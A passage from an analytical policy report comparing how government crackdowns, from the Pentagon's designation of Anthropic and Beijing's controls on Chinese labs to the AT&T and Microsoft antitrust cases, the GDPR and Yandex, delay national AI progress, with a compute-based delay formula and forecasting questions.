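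The broad view has some merit. An army that builds a model into its systems has a real problem if the developer may later change how the model behaves, even if the developer means well. But the Pentagon could have solved this by cancelling the contract and buying from someone else. The designation also restricts which tools other companies may use in their work for the Pentagon, which is much harder to justify as a precaution against one product failing.

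### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation just as it was preparing to list on the stock market. Even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the original contract, so if the claim is right, most of the damage came from other customers, such as contractors that dropped Claude as a precaution or agencies covered by Trump's ban. Anthropic had reason to give a high figure in a lawsuit, but it had as much reason not to alarm the investors it was about to approach, so the claim deserves some weight.

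Despite the harm, Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October, a month after it lost in Washington, according to Fortune. It also kept releasing frontier models. Claude Fable 5.1, which Raschka used as the yardstick for Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out around the beginning of September, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. As with the Chinese labs, models released within months of a shock are weak evidence of its lasting effects, because the company had hired the staff and arranged much of the computing power beforehand.

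Hegseth's order to contractors was the part of the dispute that could have slowed Anthropic most. Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic and sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had taken the ban on "any business" with Anthropic literally, the company could have lost much of the compute it needs to train and run models. The designation that survived is far narrower and restricts only the Pentagon's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

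An export-control order interrupted Anthropic's products more than the blacklisting did. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable or Mythos, fearing that foreign military intelligence services might misuse them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The administration lifted the controls on Fable after the company added new safeguards, and by 8 July only Mythos was still limited, to trusted American organisations. The interruption to Fable therefore lasted a little over five weeks at most. Beijing was discussing similar controls at the same time. The American order shows how quickly a government can take a frontier model off the market when it uses export law and gives the developer no time to prepare.

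### Where the two cases differ

The clearest difference is in the courts. Anthropic got a judge to strike down one designation and two broader orders within six months, and it could publish its arguments while the case went on. The NDRC gave Manus a one-sentence order with no reasons to contest, and Chinese exit rules let officials withhold their reasons from the person they bar from leaving. American courts do not guarantee protection, as the September ruling showed. But narrowing the contractor order probably did more to protect Anthropic's research than any later win on the remaining designation could.

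Anthropic also had many customers besides the Pentagon, and could go on selling to businesses in the United States and abroad. Chinese labs still have domestic customers and can look for Chinese investors, but they can't choose another government to approve their funding or their researchers' travel. If Beijing limited foreign access to their models, they would also lose the overseas market that R1 opened.

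The number of companies involved matters most for national progress. The American blacklisting affected one lab, Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google would have kept the United States at the frontier even if it had collapsed. Beijing's measures have affected at least ten companies, in ways ranging from an invitation to talks to a reversed sale. These companies include Moonshot and every developer that Stanford HAI labelled as leading the Chinese field since 2023. During the earlier campaign, labs that regulators left alone, such as Inspur's and later DeepSeek, could continue the work. A mistake in the present controls would affect all of the leading Chinese labs at once.

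Little time has passed in either case. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon's designation is nine months old, Beijing's order on Manus is just over seven months old, and Beijing's exit rules are less than three months old. A founder who decided this autumn to start a company in Singapore instead of Hangzhou would not yet have built a model, so any loss to China would not be visible.

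## What do cases outside China show?

Foreign cases point in different directions. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T twice, and both times patenting by other companies rose afterwards. Within nine months of the invasion of Ukraine, at least a tenth of Russia's active software developers had moved abroad, but mostly because of the war and sanctions. None of these cases involved a frontier AI lab, but they are still useful because researchers have had years to measure the results, unlike those of Beijing's recent controls on AI labs.

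### Yandex before the war

Yandex handles about 60 per cent of Russian internet searches and runs taxis, deliveries and online shopping. The Russian state gradually gained influence over the company. In 2016 Yandex stopped featuring news outlets that lacked a licence from the state media regulator, and it complied with each later restriction. By early 2022 only outlets friendly to the state appeared in its top headlines, according to The Bell's *How the war divided Arkady Volozh and the Yandex management*.

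The Moscow Times reported that in 2019 Yandex gave two board seats to state-appointed directors, issued the state a "golden share" (a share with special powers), and accepted a new foundation that could block transactions. According to Fortune (2022), the company was trying to prevent a law limiting foreign ownership of Russian technology firms.

This was steady pressure on one company rather than a sudden crackdown, and it did little visible damage at the time. American funds increased their stake in Yandex in 2021, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, and the company had about 18,000 employees when the war began. Nobody knows how much larger it might have grown if the state had left it alone, but investors and engineers were not abandoning it.

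### What the war changed

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin summoned about 40 business leaders to the Kremlin. Yandex's managing director, Tigran Khudaverdyan, attended after an argument inside the company about whether he should. The European Union sanctioned him three weeks later and Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, in June, citing the company's handling of news in both cases. Reiter (2022), in the exiled Russian outlet Meduza, described how the news service had ruined Yandex's reputation and driven employees away.

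The earlier pressure therefore harmed Yandex in the end. The company had lived with state control of its headlines for years, and after the war began, those headlines became a reason to punish its managers abroad. Yandex agreed to sell the news service to VK, a social network run by the son of a senior Kremlin official. Nasdaq had meanwhile stopped trading Yandex's shares, and by November their price in Moscow had fallen 60 per cent that year, even though third-quarter revenue was 46 per cent higher than a year before.

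Counts of staff who leave a country can overstate how many their employer loses. CEPA put the number of Yandex employees who had left Russia by August 2022 at roughly 1,900, or 10 per cent. But Yandex said in its annual report, summarised by www1.ru (2023), that its total staff grew by 16 per cent in 2022, to 20,900, and that the number working abroad tripled to 1,700, an increase of about 1,100. Some of these people were probably local hires for its foreign taxi business, but others must have been Russians who emigrated and kept their jobs, so Yandex lost fewer workers than Russia did, at least at first.

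In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) measured the wider exodus using a list of very active developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Researchers had recorded these developers' locations in February 2021. In June and November 2022, Wachs rechecked the profiles of 15,543 developers who had been in Russia and 19,808 who had been in ten other countries of the region, such as Poland and Romania.

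| Change by November 2022 (per cent of developers) | Russia | Ten other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Listed a new country | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Removed or obscured their location | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| Deleted their profile | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Any of these | 27.8 | 7.8 |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives an excess of about 8 per cent who reported a move, or 20 per cent if everyone who hid or deleted their details had also left. The true figure is probably nearer 8 per cent, because many people had reasons to hide their location without leaving. Press accounts tend to quote the range before subtraction, as Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over* did with "11% to 28%". Those who left had written more code and worked with more people than those who stayed, so the headcount understates the loss of skill.

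Wachs measured the effect of a war on programmers who feared conscription, opposed the invasion or worked for employers that sanctions had badly damaged. The share who had moved rose from 7.4 per cent in June to 11.1 per cent in November, after Putin ordered a partial mobilisation. No comparable movement followed the 2019 deal on Yandex's governance. The Russian case shows how quickly programmers can leave a country when they have strong reasons to go, but it provides little evidence of how many would leave because officials had fined their employer.

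### The sale of Yandex

In February 2024 the Dutch parent company agreed to sell Yandex's Russian business to a group led by its Russian managers for 475 billion roubles ($5.2 billion). bne IntelliNews' *Yandex N.V. to reinvent itself after leaving Russia* called the sale the largest corporate exit from Russia since the invasion of Ukraine. The parent's market value had averaged 918 billion roubles over the previous three months, according to RTTNews. Value the Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion* reported that Moscow requires sellers from "unfriendly" countries to accept a discount of at least half.

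Shareholders gave up about 440 billion roubles, or $4.8 billion, less the value of the businesses they kept. That is well above Alibaba's $2.8 billion fine, even though Yandex was a much smaller company. This was the clearest act of state pressure in the Yandex case and the hardest to blame on the West.

Bloomberg reported that the Kremlin apparently decided against nationalising Yandex outright because it feared losing more engineers. If so, engineers' ability to leave helped protect the company. Beijing's exit bans and travel approvals weaken that protection.

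The sale also split the company's staff, with about 26,000 employees staying with the Russian business and about 1,300 going to the parent company, which had offices in places such as Finland and Serbia and focused on AI. The parent company, now called Nebius, rents out computing power for training models, so Russia lost a company of the kind its own labs most needed.

### Russian models in 2026

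Sber, the state-controlled bank that is Yandex's main rival in AI, released its flagship model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, in July 2026 and let developers download it for free (Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026)). In October, Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, told the state news site Vesti that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps 12 months behind the best American ones. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, had given the same six-month estimate in September and said he feared the gap would persist, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva.

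These estimates come from a company describing its own products, and they look generous. Until recently, many Russian models were built on Chinese ones. Yandex, Russia's best-known technology firm, disclosed that it had begun training its Alice AI model from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B. Alibaba, the Chinese company that Beijing fined most heavily, published that model in 2024. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five Russian models and concluded that only Sber's was not built on Qwen (bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*).

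In September 2026 Yandex released a model that it had trained from scratch, though it is hardly a frontier system. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, the model has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each request, a design that suits a company short of chips. Yandex regards it as an experiment on the way to a reasoning model, according to the Russian publisher Open Systems.

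Frolov and Gref both gave the shortage of computing power as the main reason for the lag. Trade data support them. According to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis carried by To Vima, Russian imports of AI chips had fallen 84 per cent from their pre-war level. Intermediaries still supply some chips, but buyers struggle to get them in large numbers. The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race* adds that nobody in Russia had stocked up on expensive processors before the war, and that foreign companies which might have rented them out had left. Buyers in Moscow with enough money could still have bought such chips in 2021, when High-Flyer in Hangzhou bought its 10,000.

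Sber's managers can blame Washington more safely than the Kremlin, but a rival explanation, less convenient for them, is that Russia's own institutions are at fault. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a warning by Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science, that the country wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning new technology without secure property rights, political competition or independent courts. As a result, it kept failing to turn inventions into businesses. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* reports the same argument from the commentator Kiselev. He compares Russia with Iran, where sanctions at first encouraged local versions of Amazon and Uber, until members of the elite seized the companies that had succeeded.

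Weak property rights can't be sufficient to keep a country out of frontier AI, because China's courts did not protect Ant Group or Didi either, and its labs are only months behind the frontier. Weak property rights may well explain why Russia never produced a dozen rich technology companies whose engineers and profits could later go into language models. Chips probably account for most of Russia's present lag, and the loss of people for some of it. The state's treatment of Yandex probably accounts for rather little, except that it supplied grounds for sanctions and helped push an AI company abroad.

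### AT&T in 1956

The effects of American antitrust cases have been measured much better, although they involve a different kind of pressure. In January 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network through its Bell companies, from the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department lobbied against a split because it considered the company vital (the reverse of the Pentagon's role in the Anthropic dispute). A 1956 consent decree, or court-approved settlement, let AT&T keep its factories but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

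The decree released 7,820 patents, 1.3 per cent of all those then in force in the United States. Most came from Bell Labs, the research arm that had invented the transistor. Inventors have to cite earlier work, so *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared how often other companies' later patents cited these patents with how often they cited similar ones that Bell did not own.

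Other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17 per cent over the first five years, or about 1,000 extra citations. Start-ups and individual inventors cited them 32 per cent more, and large, old companies only about 6 per cent more. Bell built on its old patents less than before, but the drop was much smaller than the gain elsewhere. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed the independent chip industry "to really get started".

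The gain appeared only outside telephone equipment. Bell's local companies still bought from Bell's own factory and refused to connect anyone else's telephones, so a free patent was of little use to a rival. The published version of the paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), confirms that the increase lasted and stayed outside telecommunications. The government therefore failed to achieve its aim but unintentionally helped other industries.

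### The break-up of 1984

The government sued again in 1974. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the breakup took effect on 1 January 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) also uses difference-in-differences, this time on whole fields of technology. It compares the yearly number of patents by American inventors in fields where Bell had been active with the number in similar fields where it had not.

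Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 per cent relative to other fields, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 31 per cent. That is 1,065 extra patents a year between 1982 and 1990, or 2.6 per cent of all patents by American inventors. Because this total includes a fall of about 107 patents a year (24 per cent) at Bell itself, other companies must have added nearly 1,200 a year. The industry's research spending also rose, which makes it less likely that companies were only filing more patents without doing more research. Applying the same method to the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil gives a rise of 14.9 per cent in oil-related patents.

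For frontier AI, the most interesting result concerns Bell Labs. After the break-up, it produced a quarter fewer patents, but the number of its most-cited patents did not fall, even though many people had expected the break-up to ruin the best industrial laboratory in the world. If a leading AI lab likewise lost only routine output, its country's standing would suffer little. However, the study stops in 1990 and may miss a later decline, since a laboratory can keep producing results from earlier research for some years. Patents are also a poor measure of the long-range science that Bell Labs could fund as part of a monopoly.

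The mechanism was specific to the telephone network. Between 1982 and 1986, the share of equipment that Bell's companies bought from their former sister firm fell from 92 to 58 per cent, and over roughly the same years the number of manufacturers rose from 259 to 403. In a later summary, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023) suggest that the result would carry over to today's technology firms if they control something their rivals can't do without and those rivals are ready to enter once they have access to it. Beijing's order to Alibaba to stop tying merchants to its sites fits the first condition fairly well. But the order opened up online shopping, and a lab training a language model in 2021 needed chips and engineers, which Alibaba was not withholding.

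### Microsoft's rivals

The American case against Microsoft ended in a 2001 settlement that limited how the company could use its operating system against competitors. Thatchenkery and Katila (2022), in *Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform*, studied American firms that sold infrastructure software, such as security or database tools, for business computers running Microsoft's system. They compared firms in markets where Microsoft's own products had been strong with firms in markets where those products had been weak, for three years before and after the settlement.

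Firms in Microsoft's strongholds filed 4.2 more patents a year than the comparison group, a rise of about 70 per cent based on the regression. Small firms accounted for nearly all of the increase. But their profits fell by 9.1 percentage points as a share of sales, and they did not launch more products. Thatchenkery and Katila think Microsoft had been giving these companies tools and customers that they undervalued until they lost them. The fall in profits faded within ten years, but the rise in patents lasted.

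New companies did not rush in either. The number of private firms fell by 29.9 per cent in the markets where Microsoft had been strong and by 20.3 per cent in the others, during a slump that hit all software companies. Rong and colleagues likewise found that fewer firms started up near the Chinese platforms after the 2021 guidelines. The Microsoft case therefore looks like a success for innovation if we count only patents, but a failure if we count only new firms. The Chinese study counted deals and new firms, so part of the apparent contrast between American and Chinese antitrust may come from what researchers chose to measure.

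### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is close to the opposite of a crackdown. Legislators adopted it in April 2016, companies had until 25 May 2018 to comply, and it applied to everyone. If crackdowns do harm mostly because they are sudden and discretionary, a law like this should do little harm.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, seems to have substantially reduced both the supply of apps and funding for start-ups. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and three other economists tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law began to apply in May 2018, and the arrival of new ones fell by half. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in Europe and the United States and found that European start-ups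 raised less money after the law applied, with the largest drop among young companies. Rong and colleagues note that privacy laws in Europe and California had unintended effects like those of China's Platform Guidelines.

An app costs much less to create than a company, and many of the apps that disappeared had hardly any users, so the halving of new apps under the GDPR is not three times as bad as the 17 per cent fall in new firms near China's platforms. The comparison still weakens the case for blaming the Chinese losses on arbitrary government alone. The effects of the GDPR and China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law suggest that strict rules reduce investment even when officials announce them years ahead.

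European rules have also delayed AI products, by periods not very different from those in China:

- Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country on 31 March 2023. It returned on 28 April, after four weeks.
- Google opened its Bard chatbot in some 180 countries on 10 May 2023 but left out the European Union, where Ireland's regulator wanted more information about privacy. Europeans got it on 13 July, 64 days later.
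- Apple launched its AI features for American iPhones on 28 October 2024 and for European ones on 31 March 2025, 154 days later. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, though it was also still adding European languages.

Chinese companies waited an average of 155 days to open their first chatbots to the public. The delays in Europe, however, affected American products, and no European lab had to stop any training. European users got access some months later, and Europe's own labs, if affected at all, may have gained slightly more room to compete.

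### Comparing the cases

The table lists these cases alongside China's campaign of 2020 to 2022. The last column gives the main measured result, which is a different quantity in almost every row.

| Case | How sudden | Legal limits on the state | Firms hit | Chance to emigrate | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's platforms, 2020–22 | Days to months | Weak | A whole industry | Limited by the pandemic | 23% fewer investments and 17% fewer new firms near the platforms |
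| Yandex, 2016–24 | Gradual, then abrupt after the invasion | Weak | Mainly one | Good in 2022 | 11% of Russian developers abroad, against 3% elsewhere, mostly because of war |
| AT&T, 1956 | Seven years from lawsuit to decree | Strong | One | Good, little reason to go | 17% more citations of Bell's patents by others |
| AT&T, 1984 | Ten years from lawsuit to break-up | Strong | One | Good, little reason to go | 19% more patents in Bell's fields |
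| Microsoft, 2001 | Several years | Strong | One | Good, little reason to go | 4.2 more patents a year per rival, lower profits |
| GDPR, 2018 | Two years' notice | Strong | All that handle personal data | Good | New apps down by half |

The number of firms affected looks like the most important of these features. In all three American cases the state acted against one company, and its rivals gained something useful, such as patents, customers or access to a network. In China and under the GDPR the rules bound the rivals as well, and new activity fell. This would also explain why the GDPR belongs with China's platforms in the last column, despite its long notice and independent courts. Suddenness seems to matter less than one might expect, although it may affect companies' confidence about the next ten years, which a count of apps doesn't measure.

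The effect of legal limits is harder to judge. They probably kept the American cases narrow, since prosecutors who have to prove a violation in court will rarely take on an entire industry. If so, legal limits matter a great deal because they reduce the number of firms targeted. The chance to emigrate affects how fast a country loses people and, if Bloomberg's account of Yandex is right, how far a government dares to take a crackdown.

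Six cases are too few to settle any of this. Four features with two values each make 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover few of them. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was sudden and open to challenge in strong courts. Every other state that faced strong courts moved slowly, so nobody can tell from the table whether the courts or the slowness made the difference. The Anthropic case could help separate the two, but it is too recent to have a measured result. The outcomes measured in these cases, such as counts of patents or new apps, are also a poor guide to how good a country's best AI model is.

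## How should a forecaster allow for crackdowns?

A forecaster can roughly convert a crackdown's effect on compute into months of added capability lag, because the compute used to train frontier models has grown at a fairly steady rate for years. Counts of venture deals and patents don't allow this conversion. By this estimate, a campaign like China's adds about two months to the lag, too little to show up in the published figures. Action against the leading labs or their supply of chips could add much more.

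### A delay formula

Suppose a country's largest training run grows by a factor g every year. A crackdown then cuts it once by a share x, and growth continues afterwards at the old rate. The country reaches each level of compute d years late, where d is the time it takes to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − x). So g^d = 1/(1 − x), and taking logarithms gives

d = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(g)

Halving a country's compute, for example, sets it back by exactly one doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates the annual growth factor, g, at 5 since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months.

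The best available measurement to use for x from the platform campaign is the 22.66 per cent fall in venture investments that Rong and colleagues found in the industries closest to the platforms. If training compute had fallen by the same share, the delay would be 0.257/1.609 = 0.16 years, or 1.9 months.

Treating a fall in venture deals as an equal fall in compute is only illustrative, because none of the affected industries was AI. Alibaba's capital spending, which fell 40 per cent, is closer to compute, and a cut in compute of that size would mean a delay of 3.8 months.

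A crackdown might instead slow growth for a while. If growth falls from g to h for T years and then recovers, the delay is

d = T × (1 − ln(h)/ln(g))

If a country's annual growth factor falls from 5 to 4 for two years, it loses 3.3 months of progress. A two-year fall from 5 to 3.5 delays it by 5.3 months, and one from 4.5 to 3.5 delays it by four months. The delay is permanent unless the country later grows faster than it did before the fall.

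A forecaster should use the country's own growth rate in training compute, and China's seems to have been below 5 times a year. Yuan 1.0 used 3.54 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2021. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, used about 1.5 × 10^25. That is a 42-fold rise in just under four years, or about 2.6 times a year. Growth may also slow everywhere. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027. Increases in run length have contributed a factor of about 1.4 a year, so without them growth of 5 times a year would be nearer 3.6.

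| Yearly growth in training compute | Basis | Delay from a 22.66 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval | 1.7 months |
| 5 | Epoch AI's central estimate | 1.9 months |
| 4 | bottom of the interval | 2.2 months |
| 3.6 | central estimate without longer runs | 2.4 months |
| 2.6 | Yuan 1.0 to Qwen3-Max | 3.2 months |

The choice of growth rate matters less than the choice of x, which nobody has measured for compute.

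### Why the lag figures would not show it

China's measured lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a 1.9-month delay amounts to about 2.2 points. Epoch AI's confidence interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 ran from 141.0 to 147.2 when the model was new, which is nearly three times as wide as that difference.

The lag also moves for reasons unrelated to policy, such as the timing of launches. DeepSeek's R1 alone roughly halved it.

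A forecaster would need about 14 independent readings of the lag before the crackdown and 14 after it to tell a 1.9-month shift from chance. This rough calculation assumes that the lag typically strays 2.5 months from its average, a quarter of the ten-month range. A new reading comes only when a new Chinese model takes the lead, and Stanford HAI's chart labels six such models since 2023. At two a year, the comparison would need seven years of readings on each side of the crackdown, with nothing else changing. Epoch AI has no readings from before the campaign.

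The lack of a visible jump is therefore no evidence against a delay of two to four months, though it is better evidence against a very long one. A crackdown would have had to cut Chinese training compute by 85 per cent to produce the 14-month peak of May 2024 by itself.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a delay in compute as an equal delay in capability, which seems too pessimistic for a country that is following others. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. A five- to tenfold difference should put DeepSeek 12 to 17 months behind, but China's average lag has been seven months, about half as long.

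Individual models can depart from the formula by far more. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A Qwen3 reasoning model that Alibaba released 16 days later probably used about a hundredth as much. The formula would put them almost three years apart, but Epoch AI scored them at 147.4 and 145.3, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Learning from rivals probably accounts for much of this. According to the AI Futures Project, labs pick up one another's methods by reading papers, hiring each other's researchers and talking to rivals' models. If only half of a delay in compute carries over into capability, the 1.9-month delay shrinks to about one month. A country that led the world would have nobody to learn from, so the same crackdown would delay it more.

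**Money redirected into AI** could also shorten the delay, because a national cut in compute need not shrink the largest training runs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 for all purposes. A country could lose a fifth of its compute and still protect its biggest run. Beijing has shown some willingness to do this by subsidising compute for developers of large language models, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

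Pooling compute could have a much larger effect than subsidies. The AI Futures Project put China's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent. If Beijing gathered two-thirds of that into one project, that project would have ten times DeepSeek's share. By the formula, a tenfold increase would bring a gain of 17 months, nine times the illustrative loss from the platform campaign. The real gain would be smaller, because rival teams would have to merge and get their chips to work together.

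**Chip bans** have the opposite effect. Washington approved 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies in six months, and Beijing was expected to admit fewer than 200,000 in 2026. If those chips had been the labs' only supply, Beijing's limit would have set them back 11 months. The true delay is shorter, because the labs also have old stocks, Chinese chips and chips they rent abroad. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". It adds that the labs also spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. A formula that counts only operations leaves out that time.

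The loss of a founder is hard to include in a growth rate, because one person may make no difference or a large one. DeepSeek allows a rough estimate. R1 scored 139.33 on Epoch AI's index in January 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 139.35 when it came out 99 days later. If Liang Wenfeng had never started DeepSeek, China might have reached that level about three months later. The estimate may be too low, because Alibaba could study R1 before it finished Qwen3. Still, it suggests that losing one founder sets a country back by roughly the gap between its best lab and its second best.

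Of the effects that forecasts leave out, researchers' caution about new ideas is the hardest to measure. A researcher who avoids an unusual project because officials might dislike it uses as many chips as before, so chip counts don't capture the loss. On the related subject of security, the AI Futures Project argues that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base and took away their phones. Beijing's travel approvals are much milder, but they also restrict AI researchers.

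A forecaster could reasonably allow for a delay of zero to four months from another campaign against consumer internet companies, and up to a year from one that cut the labs off from chips.

### Questions and signs to watch

The size of the delay is half of the problem. The other half is the chance that a crackdown will happen. The confidence-and-control cycle that Singer and Sheehan describe is a natural starting point, but their paper gives no probabilities, so a forecaster has to turn it into questions that a public source can settle by a fixed date. These would suit a forecast to the end of 2027:

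| Question | What would settle it | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Will a regulator fine a leading Chinese AI lab more than 1 billion yuan? | official penalty notice | a formal case following the CAC's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot |
| Will regulators take a leading chatbot off the market for more than 30 days? | app stores | a ban on new users, as with Didi |
| Will Beijing limit foreign access to the best Chinese models? | published rule | a lab that usually publishes its weights keeps a flagship closed |
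| Will the state merge two leading labs or take control of one? | company filings | officials tell labs to share chips or staff |
| Will a Chinese model lead Epoch AI's index? | the index | a lag under two months on unpublished tests |

Past campaigns give a crude starting estimate of the chance that a new one begins in a given year. One campaign began in the nine years from 2017 to 2025, or 11 per cent a year. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with a new campaign and one without to the record, gives (1 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 18 per cent. If the controls of 2026 count as a second campaign, the rule gives 3/12, or 25 per cent. The estimate therefore depends more on what counts as a crackdown than on the arithmetic.

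Even if the chance of a crackdown is 25 per cent a year and each one causes a four-month delay, the expected delay is one month for each year of the forecast. A forecaster should barely move the central estimate and should give more attention to the unlikely case in which Beijing acts against all the leading labs at once.

Growth and jobs are the first signs that could raise or lower the starting probability, since they explained the easing of 2022 better than worries about AI did. Missing statistics can also be informative. The government stopped publishing youth unemployment for a while after the rate reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. Singer and Sheehan add that the order in which agencies sign a rule reflects their influence. The CAC signed the 2023 generative AI rules first and the NDRC second, so a new AI rule signed first by the NDRC would suggest that growth was taking priority.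 A rule that skipped the required assessment of its economic effects would suggest the opposite.

Events since July 2025 offer mixed support for the theory. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tightening and thought more might follow, depending on the economy. Beijing did tighten, most visibly over Manus. But their paper had already described investor screening and surrendered passports at DeepSeek, so a forecaster who expected the latest trend to continue would have done as well without the theory.

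The theory was less accurate about which agency would act. Singer and Sheehan associate the NDRC with growth and the CAC with control, yet the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the Manus purchase and, according to press reports, told labs to refuse American money that had not been approved.

Campaigns that punish companies and controls on what leaves the country need separate forecasts. Strong growth should make another punitive campaign more likely, while a successful Chinese AI model should make new controls more likely even if the economy is weak.

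### What published forecasts assume

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), treats state intervention mainly as a way to speed up a country's AI progress. It describes month by month how AI might overtake people. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, though their median dates were later.

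In the scenario, China's leader nationalises AI research in mid-2026. The best researchers gradually join one group, which soon controls almost half of the country's AI compute. American officials consider nationalising their own leading lab, but industry advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the president settles for stricter security. New security clearances force out some staff, but this does little damage because AI systems already do much of the work.

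The scenario put China about six months behind in mid-2026, in the middle of the four to eight months measured that spring. Its forecast of nationalisation has so far been wrong, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are still separate companies releasing competing models. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence as a top priority in the Party's increasingly centralised technology planning, so the scenario's premise was reasonable. Beijing has so far pursued that priority by guarding the labs and funding institutes, without changing who owns the labs.

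Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Then progress sped up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

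The forecast for a superhuman researcher assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it leaves out any state crackdown that would cause one. An unconditional forecast also has to include the probability of a slowdown. To use invented figures, if the chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 is 60 per cent without a slowdown, and there is a 15 per cent chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, the unconditional chance is 0.85 × 60, or 51 per cent. A crackdown on Chinese labs alone would hardly affect the result, because American labs are ahead.

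A crackdown could affect who comes second and by how much. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, China's lag in 2027 will depend at least as much on American security as on how Beijing treats its own companies.

Other forecasts focus on chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios for American and Chinese leadership in AI and calls access to chips the most important ingredient. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and would benefit from tighter export controls, but the evidence on chip shortages broadly supports its emphasis.

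*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes state action on a much larger scale, with the American and Chinese governments together delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. If compute were the only driver, spreading four years of progress over fourteen would mean cutting compute growth from 5 times a year to about 1.6. The platform campaign came nowhere near causing a slowdown of that size, and it affected only one of the two leading countries.

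### When AI speeds up AI research

A two-month delay sets a country back further if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that this has begun. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

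The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues take the report to imply that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

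If the leader is moving at m times the normal speed, a delay of d months leaves the follower about m × d months of normal progress behind. At 1.7 times the normal speed, the delay of 1.9 months equals 3.2 months of normal progress. *AI 2027* has overall progress running at about five times normal in mid-2027, which would make the same delay equal to 9.5 months. The follower would still be 1.9 calendar months behind, but the gap between the two countries' models in capability would be much larger.

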